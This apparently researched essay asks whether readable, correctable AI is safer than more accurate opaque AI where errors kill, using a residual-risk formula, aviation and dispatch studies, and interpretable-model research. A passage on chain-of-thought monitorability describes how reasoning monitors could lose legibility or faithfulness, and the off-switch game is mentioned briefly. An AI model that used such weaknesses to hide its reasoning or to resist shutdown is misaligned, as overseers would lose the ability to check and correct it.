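# Is a readable, correctable AI system safer than a more capable opaque one when mistakes are fatal?

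## What is being compared?

People now use artificial intelligence (AI) in work where one mistake can kill, such as reading medical scans and answering emergency calls. Many of the most accurate systems are neural networks, programs that learn from examples and whose calculations even their developers cannot follow. Researchers in machine learning, medicine and AI safety disagree about how much that matters. Some think a system is safer if people can read and correct its reasoning, even if it makes more mistakes. Others think the safest system is the one that makes the fewest mistakes.

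In December 2018, an audience at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, voted on a version of this question in Montreal. They were attending a session on the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, a competition that Google, several universities and the credit-scoring company FICO had organised. The hosts asked them to imagine that they had cancer and needed an operation to remove a tumour. They could choose a human surgeon who could explain anything about the operation but had a 15% chance of causing their death, or a robotic arm that would not answer questions or explain its decisions but had a 2% chance of failure. All but one of those who raised a hand chose the robot.

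At face value, the vote is easy to defend. If a failure by the robot means a death, the robot loses 20 patients in every thousand and the surgeon loses 150. *All Boxes Are Black* (2020) quotes a closer comparison from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and a "black box" AI surgeon that cures 90% but cannot explain how it works. Hinton asked whether anyone would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. Vicki Boykis, who works with data for a living, jokingly replied with a choice between two black-box surgeons that both cure 80%, one running on outdated software on a neglected server and the other on spreadsheet lookups. Her joke makes a serious point, because a cure rate describes past operations and not the condition of the machinery that will perform the next one.

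Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University whose team had entered the competition, thought the audience had faced a false choice. She and Joanna Radin objected that nothing in the story explained why the robot had to be opaque. The audience had no option to choose an accurate robot that could also explain itself. They also didn't learn how the 2% and the 15% were measured, or on which patients. Someone with a clotting disorder would have good reason to ask, and would also need some way to tell the robot about it. In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin had already urged developers to build interpretable models from the start, and she maintains that these often match opaque ones in accuracy.

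The objection weakens the vote as evidence against readable systems, because nobody in the room could choose one. It leaves open what a patient should do when accuracy and readability conflict. The human surgeon may also have been a black box, though one that would answer questions. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that people's accounts of their own decisions are unlikely to reveal how their brains reached them.

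### The terms

A life-critical setting is one where a single uncorrected mistake can kill, such as intensive care, flight or the protection of a nuclear reactor. The operator is the person who uses or supervises the system while it runs, such as a nurse, a pilot or a control-room engineer. A system is readable if a trained operator can follow its steps from input to output in the time available. It is opaque if operators can observe and test its outputs but cannot follow the steps. A system is correctable if an operator can change a step, an output or the model itself with the intended effect.

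Readability in this sense depends on who is reading and how long they have. Researchers usually count a decision tree, which is a chain of questions that ends in an answer, as interpretable. Lipton disagrees that it always is, because no reader can follow a deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules. He thinks a compact neural network could be more transparent than either.

Opacity also has different causes. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) draws on Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy, by a user's lack of technical training, and by the complexity of machine learning itself. A dosing formula that fits on a card is opaque to the nurse if the manufacturer keeps it secret. Publishing the formula would fix that, but a large neural network would still be opaque after publication because of its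 complexity.

### What there is to read

People who call an AI system "explainable" may mean different things. The plainest meaning is that the model is simple enough to follow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which builds on Lipton's scheme, calls a model simulatable if a human can reasonably inspect the whole model at once and calculate its output for a given input. Lipton notes that a decision tree may be huge even though the path through it for any one case is short. An evenly balanced tree with 1,024 possible endings needs only ten yes-or-no questions per patient, so a nurse could check those ten answers without seeing the whole tree.

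A less demanding property is decomposability, which means that each part of the model has a plain meaning, such as a branch for patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Parts with plain meanings can still mislead. Lipton observes that in a model of flu risk, the link with vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A doctor who read only the vaccination figure could draw the wrong conclusion, even if the whole model were open to inspection.

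With a post hoc explanation, the model stays opaque and a separate method explains its output afterwards. One common method, LIME, fits a simple model that imitates the opaque one on cases close to the one being explained, then lists the features that most affect the simple model's output. Hildt describes a study in which Hamza Ahmed Shad and colleagues used three neural networks to sort brain scans by stage of dementia and ran LIME on each. All three networks were more than 82% accurate on the test scans, yet LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each. Nobody knows whether the differences come from the networks or from LIME, and a doctor could not tell by looking at one of the resulting heat maps.

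People can also read the text that a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes while working towards an answer. Researchers call this text the model's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, calls it a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. On hard enough tasks, the model may need to write this text to reach the answer, a finding that *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) takes from earlier work by Emmons and colleagues. The same paper proposes measures of legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning that the answer needs). Both could disappear if developers change the rewards they use in training, or move to designs that reason in internal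 numbers instead of words. Even if the chain of thought is perfectly legible, the network that writes it is still opaque. Whether the text reflects what produced the answer is a separate question, which researchers call faithfulness.

### What there is to correct

Corrections differ in how much they change. An operator can overrule a single output, as when a doctor sees the recommended dose and prescribes another. An operator can also correct a step, such as a misread blood pressure, and let the system recalculate the rest. Editing a rule or retraining a network changes the model itself, which affects every later case. The crudest correction is to stop the system.

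*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act already requires some of these powers. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interpret its output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system "in a safe state". These requirements do not oblige the provider to let them edit the model. Software that sorts X-rays can halt safely at any moment, but a robot halfway through an artery may have no safe state to halt in unless a person can take over at once.

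The robot in the Montreal vote could not be corrected, but a real one could be. *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training*, published by Neuroscience News, describes a surgical robot called SRT-H that uses the same kind of machine learning architecture as ChatGPT. It takes spoken corrections such as "move the left arm a bit to the left" and learns from them. The person giving the correction can change a step without understanding what happens inside the network.

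Readability and correctability often go together, since people find it easier to fix what they understand, but a system can have either one alone. A nuclear reactor's protection system is readable, but its operators cannot correct it while it acts. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, quotes a 1971 engineering standard under which such a system senses one or more variables and acts when they reach values the designers fixed in advance. An engineer can therefore look up the variable, the limit and the action that follows. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, a guide for reactor designers, says that even when operators start the action by hand, it should go to completion, so by design they cannot stop it midway.

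Copenhagen's emergency medical service tried the opposite combination. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a neural network that processed emergency calls as they happened and alerted the dispatcher when the estimated probability of cardiac arrest passed a threshold. Dispatchers could respond by sending an ambulance and a physician, or ignore the alert, but they could not find out which words in the call had triggered it. Hildt uses the tool as her example of a system that gives no explanation, so users could only decide whether to rely on it.

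### Three forms of the thesis

The claim that readable, correctable systems are safer has weak, moderate and strong forms, and critics can easily attack one form while defenders are arguing for another.

The weak form is that people should prefer the readable system when both systems are equally accurate. Rudin and Radin's demand is of this kind, since they would rule out black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable model. Evidence could refute the weak form. If two systems were equally accurate but operators lost more patients with the readable one, it would be false for that setting. This could happen because reading takes time and, as Hildt warns, an explanation may give a wrong answer authority it does not deserve.

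The moderate form of the claim is that people should accept some loss of accuracy for the sake of readability, where "some" could mean half a percentage point or ten. A critic would have to show that even small losses cause more deaths than operators prevent by reading and correcting the system. A defender would have to show the reverse for a stated loss in a stated setting. Hildt reports that in medicine the opposing position is called the "Validation View", which holds that the more accurate and reliable a tool is, the less anyone needs an explanation of its output. The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar case for accuracy.

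The strong form of the claim is that no gain in accuracy justifies opacity when mistakes are fatal. Mark Watts, writing about AI in medicine, reports a recommendation close to this from the AI Now Institute, a research centre that began at New York University, that "high stakes" fields such as criminal justice and health care should not rely on black-box AI. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, told Watts that he would choose a 99% accurate black box over an 80% accurate system that explains itself. A single well-documented case could refute the strong form if an opaque system led to fewer deaths in real use than the best readable alternative anyone could build. A defender could reply that opacity wrongs people even when it saves their lives, but that is a claim about ethics, not safety.

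Domingos's preference and the Montreal vote count against only the strong form. The opaque system was ahead by 19 percentage points in the first case and 13 in the second. Someone who chooses the opaque system when the gap is that large might still accept a system that is a point or two worse if they could question it.

### The system and its operators

The three forms should be compared by how many people come to harm after the operator has acted, which cannot be determined from the model's accuracy alone. In the Copenhagen trial, the network processed 169,049 calls and identified 85.0% of the cardiac arrests, while dispatchers identified 77.5%. Blomberg and colleagues randomly assigned calls to have the network's alerts shown to dispatchers or hidden from them, and found no clear improvement when the alerts were shown. Among confirmed arrests for which the network had generated an alert,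 dispatchers recognised 93.1% when they saw it and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that could easily be chance (P = .15). In the group with visible alerts, dispatchers still missed 22 arrests that the network had identified.

The dispatchers had reason to doubt the alerts, since 2,122 of the 2,581 in that group (82%) were false. Hildt thinks it plausible that the lack of an explanation made them hesitate, but she notes that no study has examined their reasons. The trial therefore cannot show that a readable tool would have done better, but it does show that a model can find more cardiac arrests than dispatchers do without measurably increasing how many they recognise.

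It also matters which cases the model gets wrong. Lipton argues that handing over control shouldn't be expected to make outcomes worse if the model fails on the same cases as people do, but that human supervision may always have an advantage if the model fails on cases people get right. In Copenhagen, according to Hildt, the network missed fewer cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and the dispatchers also missed the ones it missed, so a dispatcher could do little to catch arrests that the network overlooked. A dispatcher might still help weed out false alerts.

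In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) treat safety as a property of the whole deployment, including its interfaces and the institution around it, and ask whether errors remain "visible, contestable, containable, and recoverable". They warn that an organisation can formally keep a human reviewer who lacks the time, evidence or authority to challenge the machine. The paper is a perspective piece with no new data, but the warning applies to readable systems as much as to opaque ones, since operators can't catch mistakes in reasoning they have no time to read.

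The same goes for the surgeon and the robot. The surgeon's 15% presumably includes the effect of the rest of the surgical team stepping in when they see something going wrong, while the robot's 2% is for a machine that nobody may question. Letting the team interrupt the robot might lower its figure if they catch real errors, or raise it if they interfere with operations that were going well.

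## How could a less accurate system cause fewer deaths?

A less accurate system can cause fewer deaths if its operators catch and repair enough of its extra errors without overruling too many of its correct outputs. The comparison depends on four rates. The error rate, e, is the share of cases in which the system's own output is wrong. The catch rate, d, is the share of those errors that the operator notices. The repair rate, c, is the share of noticed errors that the operator corrects before they do harm. The false-override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the operator overrules.

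What matters to patients is the residual risk, R, which is the share of cases that still end in harm after the operator has acted. If every uncorrected error and every false override is fatal, then

R = e(1 − dc) + (1 − e)f

The first term, e(1 − dc), covers the machine's errors that get past the operator. Suppose nurses notice 75% of a system's wrong doses and correct 80% of those in time. Then dc is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6, so 40% of the wrong doses reach patients. The second term, (1 − e)f, covers the deaths operators cause by overruling the machine when it was right.

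Noticing an error and repairing it have separate symbols because people can succeed at one and fail at the other. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, reviewed research on failure detection and described a 1976 scheme in which Curry and Gai split the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and taking corrective action. People can fail at any of these steps. A pilot who knows that an engine has failed but shuts down the wrong one has noticed the error without repairing it.

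An opaque system has its own values of d, c and f, because people can overrule its outputs too. A nurse who can't follow a dosing program's calculations can still see that it has recommended ten times the usual dose, and refuse to give it. She is less likely to notice a dose that would suit most patients but is wrong for one with failing kidneys. If the program showed her that it had used an old kidney test, she might catch that error.

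### A worked example

In an invented example, an opaque system is wrong in 2% of cases. Its operators catch and repair 10% of its errors, so dc is 0.1, and they wrongly overrule 0.1% of its correct outputs. A readable system is wrong in 4% of cases, but its operators catch and repair 60% of its errors. Because they can see its reasoning, they also find more to object to, and they wrongly overrule 0.5% of its correct outputs. The table shows the results for 10,000 patients under each system, and its last column shows the readable system with the false-override rate cut to 0.1%.

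| Per 10,000 patients (invented numbers) | Opaque | Readable, f = 0.5% | Readable, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Errors caught and repaired | 20 | 240 | 240 |
| Deaths from the remaining errors | 180 | 160 | 160 |
| Deaths from false overrides | 10 | 48 | 10 |
| All deaths | 190 | 208 | 170 |
| Residual risk, R | 1.90% | 2.08% | 1.70% |

With the higher false-override rate, the opaque system causes 18 fewer deaths than the readable one. With the lower rate, the readable system causes 20 fewer, although the machine is the same. The two systems cause the same number of deaths when operators wrongly overrule about 0.31% of the readable system's correct outputs, or 30 patients in 9,600.

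Such small changes in f matter because the readable system is right 24 times for every time it is wrong. Wrongly overruling 0.5% of its correct outputs therefore causes as many deaths as failing to repair another 12% of its errors. Reporting only how many errors operators catch omits f, which could reverse the result.

Some analyses leave out the harm done when an operator overrules a correct output. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, calculate expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, times the severity of the harm. The first factor corresponds to e and the second to 1 − dc. The paper assumes that only a system failure can lead to harm. On that assumption, the readable system in the example would cause fewer deaths than the opaque one, 160 rather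 than 180, even with the higher false-override rate.

In theory, adding an operator should never make things worse overall. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes an ideal operator who knows how reliable the machine is and weighs its output against their own observations. This operator distinguishes real signals from noise at least as well as the machine does alone. They overrule some correct outputs, but they catch enough errors to make up for it. If adding an operator raises the number of deaths, the operator must be giving their own judgement too much weight.

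When a machine is very reliable, the operator's own judgment may deserve almost no weight. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the same model to a control room where an alert tells the operator that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. An unnecessary trip to inspect the container costs 750 Israeli shekels, while cleaning one that still holds milk costs 5,040. When the operator agrees with the alert, the chance that it is wrong is 0.00003, so inspecting would cost about 750 shekels to avoid an expected loss of about 0.14. The alert is so much more reliable than the operator that the best policy is to obey it even when the operator thinks it is false.

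By the formula for R, operators likewise save lives overall only if e × dc is larger than (1 − e)f. Suppose a machine is wrong once in 10,000 cases and its operators correct 60% of its errors. They cause more deaths than they prevent if they wrongly overrule more than about six correct outputs in 100,000. AI safety researchers study a related problem in the off-switch game, a model in which a machine decides whether to let a fallible person switch it off.

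Operators sometimes rely on automation when they shouldn't, which lowers d, and sometimes reject automation that would have helped, which raises f. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call these errors misuse and disuse. Their example of misuse is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

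### How much correction is enough?

Operators would have to correct most of the errors of a readable system with a 15% error rate for it to match an opaque one with a 2% error rate. Even if nobody corrects the opaque system and nobody wrongly overrules the readable one, they would have to catch and repair 130 of the readable system's 150 errors per thousand patients, or about 87%. If they were equally good at noticing and repairing errors, they would need to notice about 93% of them and repair about 93% of those they noticed.

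False overrides further increase the share of errors that operators must repair for the readable system to cause fewer deaths. If operators overruled 0.5% of its correct outputs, they would have to repair nearly 90% of its errors. If they overruled more than about 2.4%, even repairing every error would not be enough.

These percentages come from the Montreal vote, but the result applies to a readable machine and not to the surgeon, because the surgeon's 15% presumably already accounts for colleagues' corrections.

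To match the opaque system's error rate, operators must correct a share of the readable system's errors equal to one minus the ratio of the opaque system's error rate to the readable system's. This calculation ignores false overrides and corrections to the opaque system. In Domingos's choice between 99% and 80% accuracy, operators would have to correct 95% of the readable system's errors. For the invented systems above, with error rates of 2% and 4%, they would have to correct 50%.

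The share of errors that operators must correct depends on the ratio between the two systems' error rates, so the number of percentage points lost is a poor guide to whether readability is worth the lost accuracy. If the opaque system is 99% accurate and the readable one is 98% accurate, the readable one makes twice as many errors, and operators must correct half of them to match the opaque system. With accuracies of 90% and 89%, they need to correct only one error in eleven. Defenders of the moderate form of the thesis should therefore say how accurate the opaque system is before they say how many points they would give up.

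### When the two mistakes have different costs

Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, made a similar comparison long before the current dispute. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed a way to decide whether a person or an automatic system should detect failures. The method uses the probability that each will miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit from right ones, and the likelihood of a failure. It then compares the expected value of each choice, which is the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

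Sheridan and Parasuraman's categories apply fairly well to overseeing an AI system. If the failures to be detected are the system's own errors, e is the probability of a failure, 1 − d is the operator's miss rate and f is the operator's false-alarm rate. But their basic comparison is between a person and a machine, whereas R describes a machine whose output a person may overrule. They add that their method can compare modes of automation, which is closer to the choice between a readable and an opaque system.

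They also let the two kinds of mistake differ in how much harm they do, while the formula for R counts each as one death. This could change the result of the worked example. The readable system had more deaths, 208 to 190, because all 48 of its false overrides were fatal. If uncorrected errors always killed but only half of false overrides did, the readable system would have 184 deaths and the opaque system about 185. The readable system has fewer deaths whenever fewer than about 52% of false overrides are fatal.

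In many jobs, the share of false overrides that kill is probably much lower than 100%. A doctor who overrules a correct dose will often prescribe another that is nearly as good, and a dispatcher who sends an ambulance to someone who didn't need it usually wastes a journey. Stopping a surgical robot halfway through a correct cut could be far more dangerous. Assuming that every false override kills therefore overstates the deaths from readable systems in the first two settings, but may be about right in the third.

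### Rates that move together

An organisation often can't reduce failures and improve oversight independently of each other, although Srivastava and Sah argue that it can. An operator who looks for errors more aggressively will catch more of them but also reject more correct outputs, so d and f rise together. The machine's settings also affect the operator. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled an automatic monitor that alerts a person, who then checks the data and confirms or rejects the alert. Designers usually choose the setting that gives the monitor alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting does not give the best results for the monitor and person together.

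A more accurate system can also leave the people who are meant to correct it less able to find errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that pays to keep its staff in practice at finding errors while an automatic checker does much of the checking. A better checker makes that practice less valuable from day to day, so the organisation cuts it. In a numerical example, staff and checker together detect 99.3% of errors with the best checker and 86.8% with the weakest. When the checker first fails, staff who had the best one catch only 21.5% of errors, while staff who had a less informative one catch 75.0%. Retraining begins at once, and the gap shrinks to 6 points within ten periods.

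These figures come from a model and don't show that readable tools preserve skill better than opaque ones. A readable tool that works very well could erode people's skills just as much. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found fewer growths after their clinics had introduced it, but the study can't establish that lost skill was the cause. A catch rate that an organisation measured in the first month after installing a system may be out of date by the third year.

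Gan and Gan also show that catching more errors can mean raising many more false alarms. Staff who were out of practice could raise their detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6% by accepting false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%. With a system that is wrong in 4% of 10,000 cases, they would catch about 116 more errors and wrongly reject 1,440 more correct outputs. That could be worthwhile in software maintenance, where a false alarm may mean only a second look at some code, but it would do far more harm than good if every false alarm led to a fatal override.

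### Correction has to arrive in time

A correction counts only if someone notices the error, decides what to do and does it before the harm occurs. An operator given a full explanation may notice more errors, which raises d, but spend so long studying it that fewer corrections arrive in time, which lowers c.

When an engine fails during takeoff, the standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise to continue into the air and return for an emergency landing. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) says that pilots have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide what to do and begin to stop. His mathematical model allows for false alerts, for pilots who misunderstand the situation or hesitate, and for losses that depend on which mistake they make and how late they decide. He compared the expected losses and concluded that neither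 the pilot nor the computer should always have final authority. The pilot should have it when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. In between, the choice depends on the situation.

Inagaki's work also shows that a less informative message can be more useful. The alert in a modern cockpit reads "Engine failure", which means stop before V1 and go after it, and pilots sometimes choose wrongly. He calculated that if pilots are to keep authority at all times, the display should tell them "Go" or "Abort" directly. In experiments with Takae and Moray, he found that decisions were more accurate when authority could pass between pilot and computer than when only the display was improved. Aircraft designers already withhold some information for similar reasons. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell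 may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or some 25 seconds have passed since V1.

An automatic system can also use up the time for correction by compensating for a problem and so hiding it. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes two aircraft whose autopilots counteracted a roll without the crew realising how much correction was being applied. On a China Airlines 747 in 1985, the pilot eventually switched to manual control, recovered at 9,500 feet and landed safely. On a Simmons Airlines ATR-72 in 1994, ice had built up on the wings, and the autopilot reached its limit and switched itself off. The aircraft rolled sharply and crashed before the surprised crew could regain control. The ATR-72 had clearance to descend to 8,000 feet, lower than the height at which the 747 recovered, so its crew probably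 had much less room to correct the same kind of mistake.

One way to deal with the time limit is to let the machine act unless someone objects. Inagaki reports a computer simulation of an emergency procedure for a leaking steam generator in a nuclear power plant. The expected time to finish was shortest when the computer gave operators a limited period to veto an action and then went ahead, rather than waiting for their approval. Similarly, the computer in some combat aircraft takes control and pulls up if the pilot doesn't respond to a warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. This arrangement keeps a slow operator from blocking a correct action, but it also lets a wrong action go ahead if the operator doesn't object in time.

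People have more time to intervene when harm builds up gradually, provided they know how to stop the system. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff halted it, according to Srivastava and Sah. If the losses accumulated evenly, staff could have limited them to about $49 million by stopping the software after five minutes, even without understanding the fault.

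### One flaw in many places

Residual risk is an average over cases, so it doesn't show whether deaths will come one at a time or all at once. Suppose a hundred hospitals each install separately developed software, and each version has an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that kills five patients before anyone fixes it. On average, one hospital has such a flaw and five patients die. If all hundred instead install copies of the same program, the average is still five deaths, but there is a 99% chance that nobody dies from such a flaw and a 1% chance that 500 people do.

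Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value, and the choice of criterion matters here. Someone who cares only about the average would rate the two arrangements equally, but a health minister might reasonably accept a slightly worse average to avoid the chance of 500 deaths.

Copying spreads a flaw in a readable system as widely as one in an opaque system, but it can also give more people a chance to find the flaw by reading. If operators at each of the hundred hospitals have only a 5% chance of spotting it in the first week, and their chances are independent, there is a better than 99% chance that someone will spot it. One report could then lead to a repair everywhere. In practice the chances won't be fully independent, since operators with the same training may overlook the same thing. A hospital that fixes the flaw without telling anyone also leaves the other 99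 exposed.

### Errors that stay fixed

An operator who overrules a wrong dose protects one patient. If the operator can also see that the program misreads a blood test, its developers can fix the fault and protect later patients from it. A readable system that starts out less accurate might therefore improve faster.

Suppose two systems each handle 10,000 cases per period. The opaque one makes 200 errors every period. The readable one makes 400 at first, but its error rate falls by a fifth each period, to 320 errors, then 256, then about 205. From the fifth period it makes fewer errors than the opaque system. By then it has already made 381 more errors in total, so its running total doesn't fall below the opaque system's until the ninth period, when it reaches 1,732 errors against 1,800. Operators would catch some of these errors, but patients in the early periods would still bear most of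 the harm, while the improvement would benefit later patients.

The opaque system will probably improve too, because its developers can collect cases where it failed and retrain it even if they can't follow its reasoning. If its error rate fell by just a tenth each period, the readable system's total would never drop below the opaque system's. Because the readable system starts with twice as many errors, it eventually has the lower total only if its error rate falls more than twice as fast.

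## Does making a system readable cost accuracy?

If a readable system makes twice as many errors as an opaque one, its operators have to correct half of them to match the opaque system's accuracy. But readable systems do not always make that many more errors. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that developers must always give up accuracy to get a model people can understand. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a plain meaning, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and number of past admissions. On such data, she writes, deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than a short list of rules.

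Rudin thinks the belief in a trade-off survives partly because so few people test it. Researchers who have learned deep learning but not interpretable methods may never try to build the readable model. Her example of the untested belief is a 2016 chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which shows a smooth trade-off between accuracy and explainability but isn't based on data and has no units on its axes. She suggests that anyone who introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem, which would at least show the size of the gap.

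Readability can also make a model more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, including free-text trouble tickets and accounting data on cables from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance. Her team made larger gains by reading a model's results, finding mistakes in the data and reprocessing it. The most accurate predictors they found used only a few meaningful variables. An opaque model might also have gained from the cleaner data, so some of the benefit came from having a readable model during development rather than from using one afterwards.

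### Rearrest and credit

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. A readable alternative predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two were similarly accurate, and they wrongly predicted an arrest, or wrongly predicted none, at similar rates.

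The short list is also easier to use correctly. If staff mistype 1% of entries, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A list that uses only age, sex and prior offences has far fewer entries to mistype.

However, COMPAS is a weak test of whether complexity helps. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. The comparison shows that a simple model can match a secret one. Her better evidence is that standard machine learning methods did about as well as interpretable ones when researchers used both to predict many kinds of rearrest.

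For the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge of 2018, FICO supplied the credit histories of thousands of anonymous people and asked entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default on a loan, then explain it. Rudin's team found that deep neural networks and classical linear models differed by less than 1% in accuracy, which was within the error from random sampling. The team broke the rules by submitting a readable model made of smaller models that a customer could examine one at a time. The model did not win the main competition, but FICO gave it a separate prize.

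Methods can also be equally accurate because the data contain little for any of them to find. Whether someone defaults on a loan may depend on losing a job next year, which no credit history records. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* notes that simple methods, such as simple trading rules in finance, tend to work well on noisy data. A chest X-ray often does contain the answer, so a better model can get closer to it. Evidence that a readable model matches an opaque one on loan defaults is therefore poor evidence that it would match one on X-rays.

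### Why a simple model may exist

Rudin also has a mathematical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which characters give different accounts of the same crimes. If many models fit the data well, at least one of them may be simple.

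Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this precise. Take a class of possible models, find the one with the lowest error on the training data, and choose a tolerance θ. The Rashomon set contains every model f that satisfies

error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that falls in this set.

In one example, the class contains 100,000 models, of which 1% are nearly as good as the best. A random sample of 526 represents the simple models. Each draw has a 99% chance of missing the good ones, so the chance that all 526 miss is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the class is good, a similar guarantee requires 5,156 simple models. If 5% is good, it requires 104.

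Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would choose simple models by drawing them at random. But they argue that simple models may still be spread fairly evenly among complex ones, because mathematicians have shown that some simple classes can approximate every model in a larger class. In the proof, "simpler" means only that a model comes from a smaller class, so a nurse might still be unable to read it. The proof's guarantee also depends on how models perform on all future cases, so a developer can't check in advance whether it applies.

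When several quite different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set is probably large, so a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. A developer can run the standard algorithms before deciding whether the search is worth the effort.

The tolerance matters a great deal when mistakes are fatal, because a model only one percentage point worse than the best may make twice as many errors. CORELS, the algorithm that produced the three rearrest rules, has a similar setting. It minimises the model's error rate on the training cases plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. With λ at 0.01, CORELS will allow up to one extra error per hundred training cases to make the list one rule shorter. That may be reasonable for loan decisions, but a hospital would probably want a much smaller penalty and a longer list.

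Even when a good simple model exists, finding it can be hard. Checking every possible rule list would take impossibly long even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS avoids this by ruling out most lists mathematically, and it found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute. Other kinds of readable model still take a lot of computation and expert time. Rudin thinks this effort is justified in high-stakes work, where using a flawed model would be worse than spending the extra time.

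### Ninety tables of data

A much larger comparison supports a weaker claim than Rudin's examples suggest. Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and her colleagues compared readable and opaque models on 90 public datasets. The best opaque model beat the best readable one on 62 of them (68.89%), and the readable model did as well or better on the other 28. INSEAD Knowledge reported the opposite, that people could use a readable model "without sacrificing accuracy" on almost 70% of the datasets.

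The two accounts may be closer than they look, because the accuracy gap was small on most datasets. The readable model was far less accurate on a few datasets and far more accurate on a few others. The article may be treating small gaps as no loss, but it does not give a cut-off. A safer conclusion is that readable models were usually slightly less accurate.

How much accuracy the readable models lost also depends on what the researchers counted as readable. They limited these models to seven parts, such as seven rules or the seven end points of a decision tree, reasoning that people can't hold many more in mind. A nurse with a printed checklist could follow a longer model, which might be more accurate. But the neural networks in the study had only one hidden layer, and stronger opaque models might have widened the gap.

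*Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black Box* treats transparency as a matter of degree. The most transparent model makes the same prediction for everyone, which is easy to understand but not useful to a doctor. Each added variable makes the model harder to read and may make it more accurate, so any accuracy lost by keeping a model readable depends on how many variables the developer includes.

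*Human knowledge models* tested models that use four features and are simple enough for a person to compute. These models beat large decision trees and XGBoost, a method that combines many trees, on two of four datasets. On another, the best of them scored about 5% below XGBoost. The paper calls this difference negligible in practice, but it might matter in a life-critical setting.

Goethals and her colleagues also tried training the readable model on the opaque model's predictions instead of the original answers. On average this made the readable model slightly more accurate, perhaps because the opaque model had filtered out some of the noise. A developer can therefore use an opaque model to train a readable one and give operators only the readable one.

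### Images

A short list of rules about pixels would not help a doctor, because pixels have no plain meaning on their own. Developers instead make part of a neural network readable. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as a narrowed joint or a bone spur, and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested such models on grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying birds in photographs, and found them about as accurate as standard networks on both tasks. On the X-rays, one version trained on about a quarter of the data performed about as well as a standard model trained on all of it.

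However, *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that the bottleneck often lowers accuracy compared with opaque networks. If an X-ray contains a useful sign that nobody put on the list of concepts, the model cannot use it. Some developers narrow the gap by adding a channel that carries unnamed information to the final answer, but then a doctor who checks every concept has not checked everything that affected the result. The paper proposes using an opaque model as a teacher, much as Goethals and her colleagues did, to make the final step more accurate without a hidden channel.

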